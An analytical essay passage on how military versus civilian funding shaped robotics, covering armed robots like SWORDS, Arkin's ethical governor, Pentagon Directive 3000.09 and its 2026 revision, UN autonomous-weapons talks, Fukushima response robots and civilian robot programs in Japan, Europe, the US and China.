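The practice of keeping people away from robots explains much about the kinds of safety that military programs funded. On DARPA's closed courses, this was cheaper and more reliable than making a robot safe to be near. For its Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles program, the agency chose a wheeled robot that weighed about 100 kg and had a top speed of about 3 miles per hour, which made it much less hazardous than earlier vehicles. Civilian factories also kept people and robots apart, so military funders were not unusually careless by the standards of the time.

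The dates are also evidence against neglect. ISO published its contact limits in 2016, after the Marines had put LS3 into storage, so Boston Dynamics could not have designed the robot to meet them, although earlier German recommendations existed.

But LS3 was meant to walk with a squad, and it sometimes fell. DARPA's publicized goals did not include a limit on how hard the robot could hit a Marine or a safe way for it to fall. DARPA may have handled these risks through training and by telling people to keep clear, as armies do with trucks and live mules. Even so, LS3's job was to stay close to people, so distance cannot explain why the goals left out contact safety.

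The most likely reason is that nobody involved in LS3 had as strong an incentive as the German insurers. Neglect fairly describes LS3's published goals, but not military robotics as a whole. ISO's new standard for balancing robots won't fill this gap because it excludes military robots.

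## What rules for armed robots came out of defense funding?

In 2007, the Army sent SWORDS, a bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top, to Iraq. Its base was the Talon, a small tracked robot that the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller already made and that soldiers drove by radio toward suspected bombs. A soldier also aimed and fired the machine gun by remote control.

The safeguards dealt mainly with faults and poor radio links. Michael Zecca, who managed the program, told Wired in 2007 that a weak signal had once delayed orders by as much as eight seconds. A person can walk about 11 meters in that time, so the robot might have shot someone who was out of view when the soldier gave the order to fire. The Army made the robot ignore late commands and added a three-step arming procedure and a kill switch.

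Three of the robots went to Iraq, and there is no public record of them firing in combat. In 2008 an Army official, Kevin Fahey, said that a gun had moved when nobody intended it to, and news sites reported that the Army had pulled the robots out. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller told Popular Mechanics that they were still in Iraq. He acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006, and blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated on a slope. Although Quinn's company sold the robots, he also admitted that commanders kept them in fixed positions. This left them with little advantage over guns on tripods.

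Foster-Miller's next model, MAARS, was larger and modular. Users could swap its gun for an arm and gripper, according to a photograph caption in Connecticut Public's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame*. The company advertised no-fire zones and a limit that kept operators from aiming the gun at their own position. Marines experimented with MAARS, but no combat deployment is documented.

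A person chose every target for both robots, so neither was an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets on its own once activated. The Army was already paying for research on whether such a weapon could comply with the law.

### The ethical governor

In 2006 the Army Research Office began funding Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, to design software that would hold an armed robot to the laws of war. Arkin described the result in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Its central part, the "ethical governor", sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It works in four steps:

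1. It converts data from the sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
2. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, which come largely from the laws of war. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, which comes from the orders for that mission. If it finds none, it blocks the attack, so the robot holds fire by default.
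4. It estimates the damage to civilians and their property for each available weapon, aiming pattern and firing position. It then looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm. The more important the target, the more harm the governor will accept, but it blocks the attack if every option exceeds the limit.

The governor can therefore allow an attack, alter it or stop it. Suppose a robot proposes a missile strike on a vehicle it has orders to destroy. If the missile would also damage a nearby house, the governor might substitute a smaller weapon or a different angle. If the vehicle were parked beside a hospital and every option would hit the hospital, the governor would stop the attack.

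Arkin added two more parts. One compared the damage from an attack with the estimate made beforehand. If the weapon had done more harm than expected, a value Arkin called "guilt" rose, and once it passed a threshold, the robot could not use that weapon for the rest of the mission. The other part showed operators what they were taking responsibility for and recorded their decisions, including any decision to override the governor.

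Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, with an unmanned aircraft. One scenario copied a 2006 event in which American officers in Afghanistan saw a large group of Taliban fighters but did not attack because the men were standing in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack. In another scenario, it allowed a strike on enemy vehicles after choosing a weapon and a release point.

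These tests showed that the software could apply rules to facts, but not that a robot could establish those facts, because the simulation supplied the governor with data on which people were fighters and where the cemetery was. DARPA had similarly simplified LittleDog's task by giving the robot a nearly perfect map of the ground. Dividing the problem was reasonable in both cases, but soldiers who kill civilians by mistake often know the rule and misjudge who is in front of them.

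### The Navy's report

The Office of Naval Research paid for a broader study by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University. Their 2008 report, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, warned against the common belief that robots will do only what people program them to do. Large programs contain millions of lines of code written by many programmers, and nobody can predict exactly how all the parts will interact.

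Lin, Bekey and Abney recommended combining fixed rules with learning, because rules alone would not cover every situation and a robot that only learned could pick up unwanted behavior. They thought a military robot needed to follow the laws of war and its rules of engagement, much as a soldier does on duty, but did not need a complete human morality.

The three philosophers and engineers also worried about haste, caused partly by Congress's 2015 target for unmanned combat vehicles. Their Navy-funded report thus criticized the schedule that had helped to justify DARPA's desert races. Military funding evidently did not prevent them from giving unwelcome advice, although they took for granted that the military would build such robots.

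### Directive 3000.09

The rule the Defense Department adopted, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", came from its own policy staff. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, as Scharre (2023) notes in a commentary on the later revision, and Deputy Secretary Ash Carter issued it in November 2012. The directive defined a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it could choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The directive's stated aim was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

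The Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was closer to the Army's concern with SWORDS than to Arkin's project. It required realistic testing, controls that operators could understand, and a way to end an attack that went beyond what the commander intended, but it did not require an ethical governor. Senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions included supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary could waive the reviews in an urgent case.

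The best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible and that the judgment could concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person therefore does not have to approve each shot. A commander could probably meet the requirement by sending a drone to search a set area for enemy radars and destroy any it found within two hours, without seeing the targets beforehand.

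The Biden administration revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide weapons through the reviews, but no major new limits. It also quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, as saying that the revision did "not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had repeated the phrase about human judgment without clarifying it.

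It is difficult to tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, over months of questions, the department would not explain in any detail how officials were applying them. If no weapon has failed a review, developers may be designing carefully because they expect one, or approval may be a formality, and outsiders have no way to find out which.

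### Principles and benchmarks

In February 2020, between the two versions of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department adopted five principles requiring artificial intelligence to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the closest to an engineering requirement, because it requires that people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09* linked the 2023 revision to these principles, so they became part of the policy for weapons that use artificial intelligence.

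Principles of this kind are hard to test. In 2024, DARPA started a program to address this called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer who invented three laws for robots. DARPA hired seven teams, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks. These are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. For example, an empty stretch of ocean should score as easier than a street market, and a system might be ready for the ocean but not the market.

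ASIMOV addresses a gap in Arkin's work, which offered no scale for judging when a machine was good enough. But people can't score a machine until they agree on the right answers, and military lawyers disagree about many cases. Directive 3000.09 is older than the program, so a weapon can pass the current reviews without meeting any ASIMOV benchmark.

### The rewrite of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced one from the Biden administration. It gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which led to a dispute with the AI company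 Anthropic.

The 90 days ended on September 3, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest the department has made public. Preparations for using more autonomous weapons have moved faster. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

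Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy could endanger American troops as well as civilians. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked whether the department's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego also pointed out that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting the wrong people, because the resulting outrage might make the United States lose the use of a foreign base.

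Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is plausible when failures would kill its own troops. Commanders have a weaker practical reason to insist on reliability when the victims would be foreign civilians, so the law matters more in those cases.

A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text is much less strict. It defines a class of weapons that need no further human action after activation and sets out how to approve them.

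Congress may make parts of the policy harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and give the phrase more content. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements:

- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control;
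- the weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- the department must collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The committee's bill, which is not yet law, would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But the committee broadly endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the department's operational testing office to confirm that these weapons work against an adaptive enemy, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

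Neither the directive nor the draft bill fully settles what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software combining sensor data and picking targets should count as a weapon system, even if a person or another machine fires. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions. Human involvement did not stop the United States from mistakenly striking a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. The US had labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date.

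### The case for letting machines decide

Arkin argues that robots might one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. He often cites a 2006 Army mental health survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines in Iraq agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

A robot has no fear or desire for revenge. It also doesn't need to defend itself, which Arkin considers its main advantage. A soldier who sees someone reach under a coat may have to shoot before finding out why, but a robot could wait, since being wrong would mean losing a machine. US officials have made a related case at the United Nations, saying that autonomy can make force more precise and that human judgment in war is often flawed, according to SUN MEDIA's *矽谷新創推武裝機器人上戰場 引發軍事AI倫理爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese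 press summary.

The argument about self-defense is good, but it supports cautious robots more than autonomous ones. A remote operator miles away can also wait safely. Autonomy is useful when the radio link fails or events move too fast for a person, but a robot that waits in those situations may lose much of its military value. An armed service would have to accept that loss to get the benefit Arkin describes.

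### Can a machine recognize a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's most persistent critics, argues that robots cannot tell civilians from fighters. Someone carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a guard at a wedding. He thinks better cameras would not solve the problem, because the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The Geneva Conventions leave much to common sense, and a later protocol defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants.

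Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that will do the least damage, which computers can help with. The hard problem is deciding whether a particular military gain is worth any civilian deaths. The ethical governor calculates the first, but for the second it relies on a limit on acceptable harm that a person has entered in advance for each kind of target.

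Arkin replies by proposing to restrict where the robots work. A robot used against snipers, or in a zone that civilians have left, might need far less understanding than a soldier on patrol. This restriction answers Sharkey's objection for some missions at sea or in the air, but it helps little in a city, where civilians often stay or come back. Arkin has also supported a moratorium until robots can meet the standard, but not a permanent ban.

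In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) similarly accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but thinks that close ground combat needs human judgment. He led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated enemy fighters. They hit two other Rangers, who survived.

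In his example, human judgment failed under nearly ideal conditions, with experienced soldiers and several sources of information. Ramos says that software might have caught the contradictions, but a machine given the same reports would probably have fired too. The example better supports using software to check a commander's decision than to replace it.

### Who is responsible?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School who founded an arms control group with Sharkey and others in 2009, argues that a person must make the decision to kill because the law requires someone to weigh the circumstances and answer for the result. If a robot kills a family by mistake, the commander can blame the software, the programmer can blame the data, and a court may find that nobody intended the attack or could have foreseen it.

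The Defense Department holds that responsibility stays with the operator and the chain of command. Horowitz has said that it may move from one person to another but does not disappear. Arkin's design would at least record who authorized what, and the Senate committee's bill would require data on how the weapon chose its target.

Records would help investigators, and a military can decide to hold commanders responsible for whatever their weapons do. Asaro's objection is still persuasive when a commander followed every procedure and the machine failed in a way no test had revealed. Punishing the commander would be unfair, but otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the harm to the victims. The same difficulty arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but a weapon that chooses its own targets can fail in many more ways.

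### Does funded ethics make the weapons acceptable?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and one of the three researchers behind the study of defense funding calls, argues that military talk of accuracy confuses hitting a chosen target with choosing the right one. A missile that lands exactly where it was aimed can still kill the wrong people. Research on making weapons ethical is open to the same criticism if it assumes that the machine can already identify the enemy. Such research can also make the weapons seem acceptable by shifting the discussion from whether to build them to how to build them.

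Arkin replies that militaries will build these weapons anyway, and that civilians are better off if somebody works on restraining them. The timing partly supports him, since the Army was already developing SWORDS, an armed robot, when it began funding his research.

Suchman's concern is hard to dismiss, however, because the Army funded the work but did not have to use it. Neither version of Directive 3000.09 required anything like the governor. The research gave officials and companies a reason to believe that the legal problem could be solved, although the solution ran only in a simulator. There is no good evidence of how many people it persuaded. The best test of the funders' intentions would be whether they ever cancel a weapon because it scores badly on a benchmark such as ASIMOV's.

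### The talks in Geneva

An internal directive binds only the department that issued it, and a new administration can rewrite it. Many governments therefore want a treaty. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The US delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument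 or were open to negotiating one, though its headline put all 98 in favor.

The delegates agreed instead that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating about halfway through the drafting.

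## What did robotics look like where civilian agencies paid?

Engineers in Japan, Germany and Switzerland built advanced robots with little or no military money. Their work gives only a rough idea of how American robotics might have developed without the Defense Department, because funding was not the only difference between the countries. Japan had car and electronics companies that wanted factory robots, and it has an aging population and too few care workers. Until late 2013, its safety law also generally required employers to fence off any industrial robot with a motor stronger than 80 watts, so manufacturers had little reason to sell strong arms that could work beside people.

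### Japan's factories and humanoids

The Japanese government promoted robots mainly to help industry. In 1980 robot makers set up a leasing company that could borrow cheaply from a state bank, so small factories could rent machines they couldn't afford to buy. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's timeline of nuclear robots lists a trade ministry project on robots for hazardous work that ran from 1983 to 1990 (JAEA, 2024). DARPA funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle during some of the same years.

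Honda, a private company, built the best-known Japanese robots with its own money. It began studying two-legged walking in 1986 and kept the project secret for ten years. In 1996 it showed P2, a 210-kilogram humanoid that could climb stairs without a cable. ASIMO followed in 2000. Honda made it only 1.2 meters tall so that it could reach light switches and be level with a seated adult, and never put it on general sale.

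ASIMO and BigDog were each suited to the kind of place their funders had in mind. ASIMO planned its steps so that the center of pressure under its feet stayed within the soles. This works well on a flat floor, but on loose rocks a foot may not land as planned. BigDog reacted to each footfall and could cope with much rougher ground.

From 1998 to 2002 Japan's trade ministry funded humanoids for jobs such as patient care and driving construction machines, and Kawada Industries built several of them. From 2013 the government also subsidized care robots, such as machines that help lift a person out of bed, but care homes have been slow to buy them. Robots that lift people have to touch them, and Japanese researchers contributed heavily to ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

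### The universities' vows

Japanese universities mostly stayed out of military research by choice. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, vowed in 1950 that scientists would never take part in research for war. It renewed the vow in 1967, after news that the US military had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan, according to The Japan Times (2017).

In 2015 Japan's Defense Ministry started a fund for basic research that might eventually be useful for its equipment. The fund grew from ¥300 million in its first year to ¥11 billion (about $100 million) in fiscal 2017, according to an editorial in The Japan Times (2017). In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan affirmed both earlier vows in its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017).

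None of the three statements is a law. The 2017 statement asked each university to set up its own review of proposals that might serve military research. The Council objected to the new fund mainly because defense officials, rather than outside experts, would oversee the projects. It feared that the government would gain more influence over what researchers studied and what they could publish.

The ministry promised to avoid this. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists its assurances that researchers could publish freely, that the ministry would not classify their results, and that program officers would not intervene in the research. DARPA's program managers routinely intervene, so on paper the Japanese fund gave researchers much more freedom.

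Many universities still decided not to apply after the 2017 statement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Not Conducting War Technology Research*. In 2022 the Council softened its position, acknowledging that civilian and military technologies overlap. Asia Education Review's *University interest surges as applications triple for Japan's defence fund* calls this a reversal, but the Council did not withdraw the 2017 statement. The acknowledgment did make it easier for a university to treat a defense grant as ordinary basic research.

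Applications from universities and similar institutions roughly tripled to 123 in 2025, then rose to 291 in 2026. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi welcomed the increase as a clear change in academic attitudes, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). The ministry chose 47 projects, 30 of them from universities, according to 环球杂志's *日本这盘棋，下得有点大* (2026), a critical article in a Chinese magazine. About one university application in ten succeeded, compared with one in six in 2025.

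Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and a more dangerous world. The government is also encouraging it through a strategy, adopted in July 2026, to build foundations for defense research at universities and national institutes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*.

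### Why American robots entered Fukushima first

On April 17, 2011, five weeks after a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its operator, Tepco, sent two PackBots into the reactor buildings. The PackBot is a small tracked robot made by iRobot, a Massachusetts company. DARPA had funded its early development, and soldiers had used it in Afghanistan and Iraq to search caves and dispose of bombs.

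Remote-controlled construction machines were already working outside, where they began clearing radioactive debris on April 6, according to *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (Asama, 2021). But the PackBots were the first robots inside the reactor buildings, where they measured radiation, temperature and oxygen. Japan was famous for its robots, and many people there asked why none of them had gone in.

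Japan had built robots for nuclear emergencies after an accident in September 1999, when technicians at a fuel plant in Tokaimura poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction. Two workers died. The trade ministry then spent ¥3 billion, about $28 million at the time, on six robots, and two other organizations built more. *Japan’s Decline as a Robotics Superpower* (Sakai, 2011) presents Japanese news reports on what became of the six. *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system* (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017) describes what happened to the atomic energy agency’s robots.

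| Robot | Builder | Purpose | Condition in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERT (two units) | Toshiba | Enter first and gather information | Given to Tokyo's fire service; whereabouts unknown |
| SWAN | Hitachi | Turn valves and take samples | Disabled and on display in a science museum |
| MARS (two units) | Mitsubishi | Open doors and carry loads upstairs | Dismantled for parts |
| MENHIR | Cybernetics, a French firm | Move heavy obstacles and cut pipes | Gathering dust at Tohoku University |
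| RESQ (four units) | Atomic energy agency | Inspect buildings | In storage, without maintenance or trained operators |
| RaBOT | Atomic energy agency | Inspect buildings | Abandoned |

The ministry's money had to be spent within one fiscal year. Engineers finished the prototypes in about seven months and demonstrated them in March 2001. A panel that included Tepco then judged them unsuitable for immediate use because of their large size and unreliable remote control. These were reasonable complaints about prototypes, but there was no money to fix the problems or train operators.

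Some robots remained. Satoshi Tadokoro, who builds rescue robots at Tohoku University, said in CRASAR's *Word from Japan on robots and Fukushima* that one machine from after the 1999 accident was measuring radiation during the Fukushima crisis. The atomic energy agency also got two of its RESQ robots working again. It moved one robot's vulnerable electronics to the far end of a 50-meter cable and divided the system into units that workers could carry. That robot entered the plant in September 2011, with a PackBot providing its camera view.

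A newer Japanese robot, Quince, had won competitions for driving over rubble, but its team still had to write manuals and check whether it could withstand the radiation. The OSINT Journal (2012), reposting a newspaper report, quotes the project leader, Koyanagi, as saying that the PackBot was "ready like cup noodles", whereas his team had to start by kneading flour and water. Quince first went in that June. In October it surveyed the fifth floor of one reactor building, then lost communication on the way down and never came out.

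The Japan Times' *New role for robots in Japan* (2011) blamed the gap on American military funding and on the Japanese nuclear industry's insistence that its plants were safe. The US military had bought more than 3,500 PackBots and similar iRobot machines for $120,000 or more each. That comes to at least $420 million, about 15 times what the Japanese trade ministry spent on its six robots. The sales also paid for manuals, spare parts and years of fixing faults in the field.

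The belief in nuclear safety probably did more harm than the lack of military money. Buying an emergency robot would have meant admitting that an emergency could happen. According to the reports Sakai presents, Japanese officials and researchers felt uncomfortable about studying both major nuclear accidents and military technology.

MENHIR offers unusually good evidence that a civilian owner could keep nuclear robots ready if it was willing to pay for them year after year. Its French builder used the same design for a second robot, which it sold to a German company owned mainly by electric utilities. That robot was still in service in 2011, and the company regularly trained about 30 operators. France's nuclear industry also kept a fleet of emergency robots and trained people to drive them. The United States had 104 reactors but no such group, according to The Robot Report's *Robots at the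 TEPCO nuclear facility in Fukushima, Japan*. American robots were available because of two wars, with little contribution from the American nuclear industry.

PackBots were not a complete solution either. They sat unused for weeks in Japan because of concerns about heat and radiation, according to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*. Fortune's *Robots have failed Fukushima Daiichi and Japan* (2013) went further, describing the donated American robots as "missing in action" while laborers did dangerous work instead. That is unfair to the PackBots, because Asama records that Tepco used them many times. But no robot at the time could get close enough to the melted fuel to take proper measurements.

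### SCHAFT's detour through DARPA

The Fukushima nuclear disaster led DARPA to start its Robotics Challenge, and a Japanese team dominated the first round. Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi had worked on humanoids at the University of Tokyo for about a decade. By 2010 they had developed a compact, liquid-cooled motor that delivered high power without overheating. They fitted their motors to a pair of legs from Kawada, and Urata demonstrated the robot's balance by kicking it repeatedly.

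SCHAFT's founders were university researchers who wanted to enter DARPA's competition but could not accept money from a military agency, so they resigned and started the company. IEEE Spectrum pieced this account together from papers, earlier articles and interviews because the company had stopped talking to the press.

SCHAFT struggled to raise money from Japanese investors, although an incubator and an investment company eventually backed it. Google approached SCHAFT in mid-2013 and bought it before the Trials that December, so its success there cannot have prompted the purchase. The team had built copies of the tasks and practiced them repeatedly. According to DARPA, it scored 27 of 32 points, and the next team scored 20.

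SCHAFT's reason for withdrawing is less certain. In January 2014, Google was rumored to want no financial ties to the US military. In March, DARPA announced that SCHAFT would stay in the competition but fund itself, as IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals* reported. SCHAFT withdrew completely in June. Gill Pratt, DARPA's program manager, said that SCHAFT no longer needed the funding and wanted to concentrate on a commercial robot, according to Engadget's *DARPA's top robotics challenge contender to become a commercial Google robot* (2014).

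Google had said it did not plan to become a military contractor, which may well explain the decision in March. But by June, SCHAFT was no longer taking military money, so avoiding it was no longer a reason to leave. Pratt's explanation is therefore more convincing for the departure, though Google may also have disliked the publicity. The commercial robot never reached the market. Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed SCHAFT in 2018, a year after selling Boston Dynamics.

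The University of Tokyo's restriction kept DARPA's money off campus, but the university's research still ended up in a DARPA program. SCHAFT's most important technology, its motors and balancing legs, came from a civilian laboratory. DARPA provided a set of tasks, a deadline and a reason to turn the legs into a complete robot.

### Arms that are safe to touch, and a Swiss walking robot

Germany's aerospace center, DLR, started developing robot arms for use in space, where they have to be light. Lightness also makes an arm less dangerous on Earth. DLR put a sensor in each joint to measure the twisting force, and software calculated what that force should be, given the arm's weight and motion. If the two differed, the arm had probably touched something, and it could stop or give way within a fraction of a second.

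The industrial robot maker KUKA turned this design into a commercial arm. DLR's researchers also borrowed crash-test dummies from the car industry and hit them with robots of several sizes. They found that an ordinary blunt blow at up to 2 meters per second was unlikely to cause a serious head injury, but that a robot could do much more damage by pinning someone against a wall. From 2006, the European Union funded related research by DLR, KUKA and several universities in a project called PHRIENDS.

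DLR is not purely civilian, since it also does defense research. But the funders of this work wanted robots that could share a room with people, and engineers studied what happens when a robot hits someone. DARPA's published goals for its robot mule, LS3, included nothing comparable.

The Swiss university ETH Zurich developed the walking robot ANYmal with support from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Union. Early versions had springs in the joints that absorbed shocks and helped measure force. One of its first realistic tests was a competition run by the French oil company Total for robots that could inspect oil and gas sites. ETH researchers founded ANYbotics in 2016 to sell the robot.

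DARPA became involved later, when it funded CERBERUS, the team that won the Subterranean Challenge with ANYmals. The robot could already walk well by then, and DARPA's money mainly paid for work on getting several robots to explore and map underground spaces together.

### The National Robotics Initiative

The United States also had a large civilian program. The National Science Foundation had funded robots since the 1970s, including factory arms, an underwater explorer and Nursebot, a mobile assistant for elderly people. Robohub's *NSF’s 40-year history supporting US robotics research* (2014) also describes a three-ton, six-legged walking machine at Ohio State University that the foundation and DARPA supported jointly. The machine was meant to carry industrial and military cargo over rough ground.

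In 2011 the Foundation and other agencies launched the National Robotics Initiative for "co-robots", which work beside people or cooperate with them. The agencies also requested proposals for research on ethics and social effects. *The National Robotics Initiative* (Hicks and Simmons, 2019) reports that the agencies spent about $241 million on 310 awards in the first five years. The Defense Department joined in later rounds, so the program was not entirely civilian.

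Hicks and Simmons wanted to know whether the money had brought new people together. They found 143 pairs of funded researchers who had published together with the program's support. They counted a pair as new if its first joint paper was funded by the program and the two had never shared an institution on any joint paper. Of the 143 pairs, 31 were new, or about 22 percent. Researchers were also more likely to publish in several fields outside traditional robotics when the program funded the work.

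The result is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Researchers find new coauthors under any grant, and Hicks and Simmons did not measure how often similar roboticists outside the program did so. They could find publications for only 138 of the 310 awards, partly because many were recent. Researchers can also find new coauthors without working on new problems.

Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019), in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get*, cite the 22 percent figure in an argument about military money. They approve of the program's influence but point out that it set out to influence researchers, and ask why DARPA would be any different. They are right that civilian funders have agendas too. But the figure can't be used to compare how much influence the two kinds of funder have, because nobody made the same count for DARPA.

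### China's cheap walking robots

China's government is trying to build an industry around walking robots. In 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics and other advanced technology. Local governments have added their own investment funds and training centers for robots.

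The clearest result of civilian funding is low prices. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged robot Spot in 2020 for $74,500. A year later Unitree, a Hangzhou company that has since pledged not to arm its robots, offered a smaller, less capable one for $2,700. State support was not the only cause. Unitree's founder built his first robot dog as a student, and Chinese factories already made cheap motors and batteries for drones and electric vehicles.

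China is a poor example of civilian funding because its government encourages the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces. American military research may also have helped Chinese companies. MIT published details of the powerful electric leg motors in its DARPA-funded Cheetah robot, and many low-cost robots now use a similar design.

### Which differences match the funding?

The difference in contact safety matches the funding fairly well, but a robot's job mattered more than whether its funder was civilian. DLR, Japan's care programs and the National Robotics Initiative all aimed for robots that could work close to people, while DARPA usually tested its robots on courses closed to the public. However, Japan's nuclear robots protected their operators by keeping them far away, much as a bomb-disposal robot does, and Japanese factories kept strong robots behind fences because the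 law required it.

Military money also helps explain why PackBots were reliable and available in large numbers. The crucial money was for buying and using the robots. Boston Dynamics had much more research funding for LS3 than the Japanese engineers had for any of their nuclear robots, but the Marines did not buy LS3, and it ended up in storage too.

The ability to walk corresponds least closely to the source of funding. Honda's humanoids, SCHAFT's legs and ANYmal all came from civilian work. DARPA's influence is clearer in the emphasis on rough ground and heavy loads than in the use of legs. Even so, ANYmal's developers could draw on decades of published research on balance, including work DARPA had funded in Marc Raibert's laboratory, without paying for it or accepting DARPA's terms. ANYmal therefore does not show how quickly a purely civilian field would have learned to build walking robots.

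## Did the money change the direction of research?

Defense agencies paid for much of American robotics, but that alone doesn't show that they changed its direction. They may have drawn researchers away from problems they would have preferred, or paid for work they already wanted to do. Or officials and researchers may have changed each other's plans over many rounds of proposals and programs. Each explanation predicts something different about what researchers did before and after they were funded.

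| Explanation | Before the money | After the money |
|---|---|---|
| Funders redirected the field | Researchers were working on other problems | They drop the military problem |
| Funders paid for what researchers wanted | Researchers were already pursuing the problem | They find another funder and continue |
| Each influenced the other | Officials borrowed researchers' ideas and added military requirements | The ideas survive and the requirements fade |

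A stronger test would compare researchers who won military contracts with similar ones who narrowly lost. Robotics has no well-known study of this kind, and Japan differed from the United States in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the effect of military funding. The best evidence therefore comes partly from other fields.

### Forman and Kevles on physics

For almost 40 years, historians have debated whether military funding changed the direction of American physics. In 1987 the historian of science Paul Forman argued that it had shifted the field from fundamental questions toward techniques and devices the military could use.

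Kaiser (2020) gives the main figures in an MIT lecture on Forman's article. Funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons, supplied 96 percent of this funding in 1949. Their share rose to 98 percent by 1954, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

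Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied that physicists had largely kept their intellectual independence. He wrote in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished and diversified under military patronage. The growth included particle physics as well as fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics.

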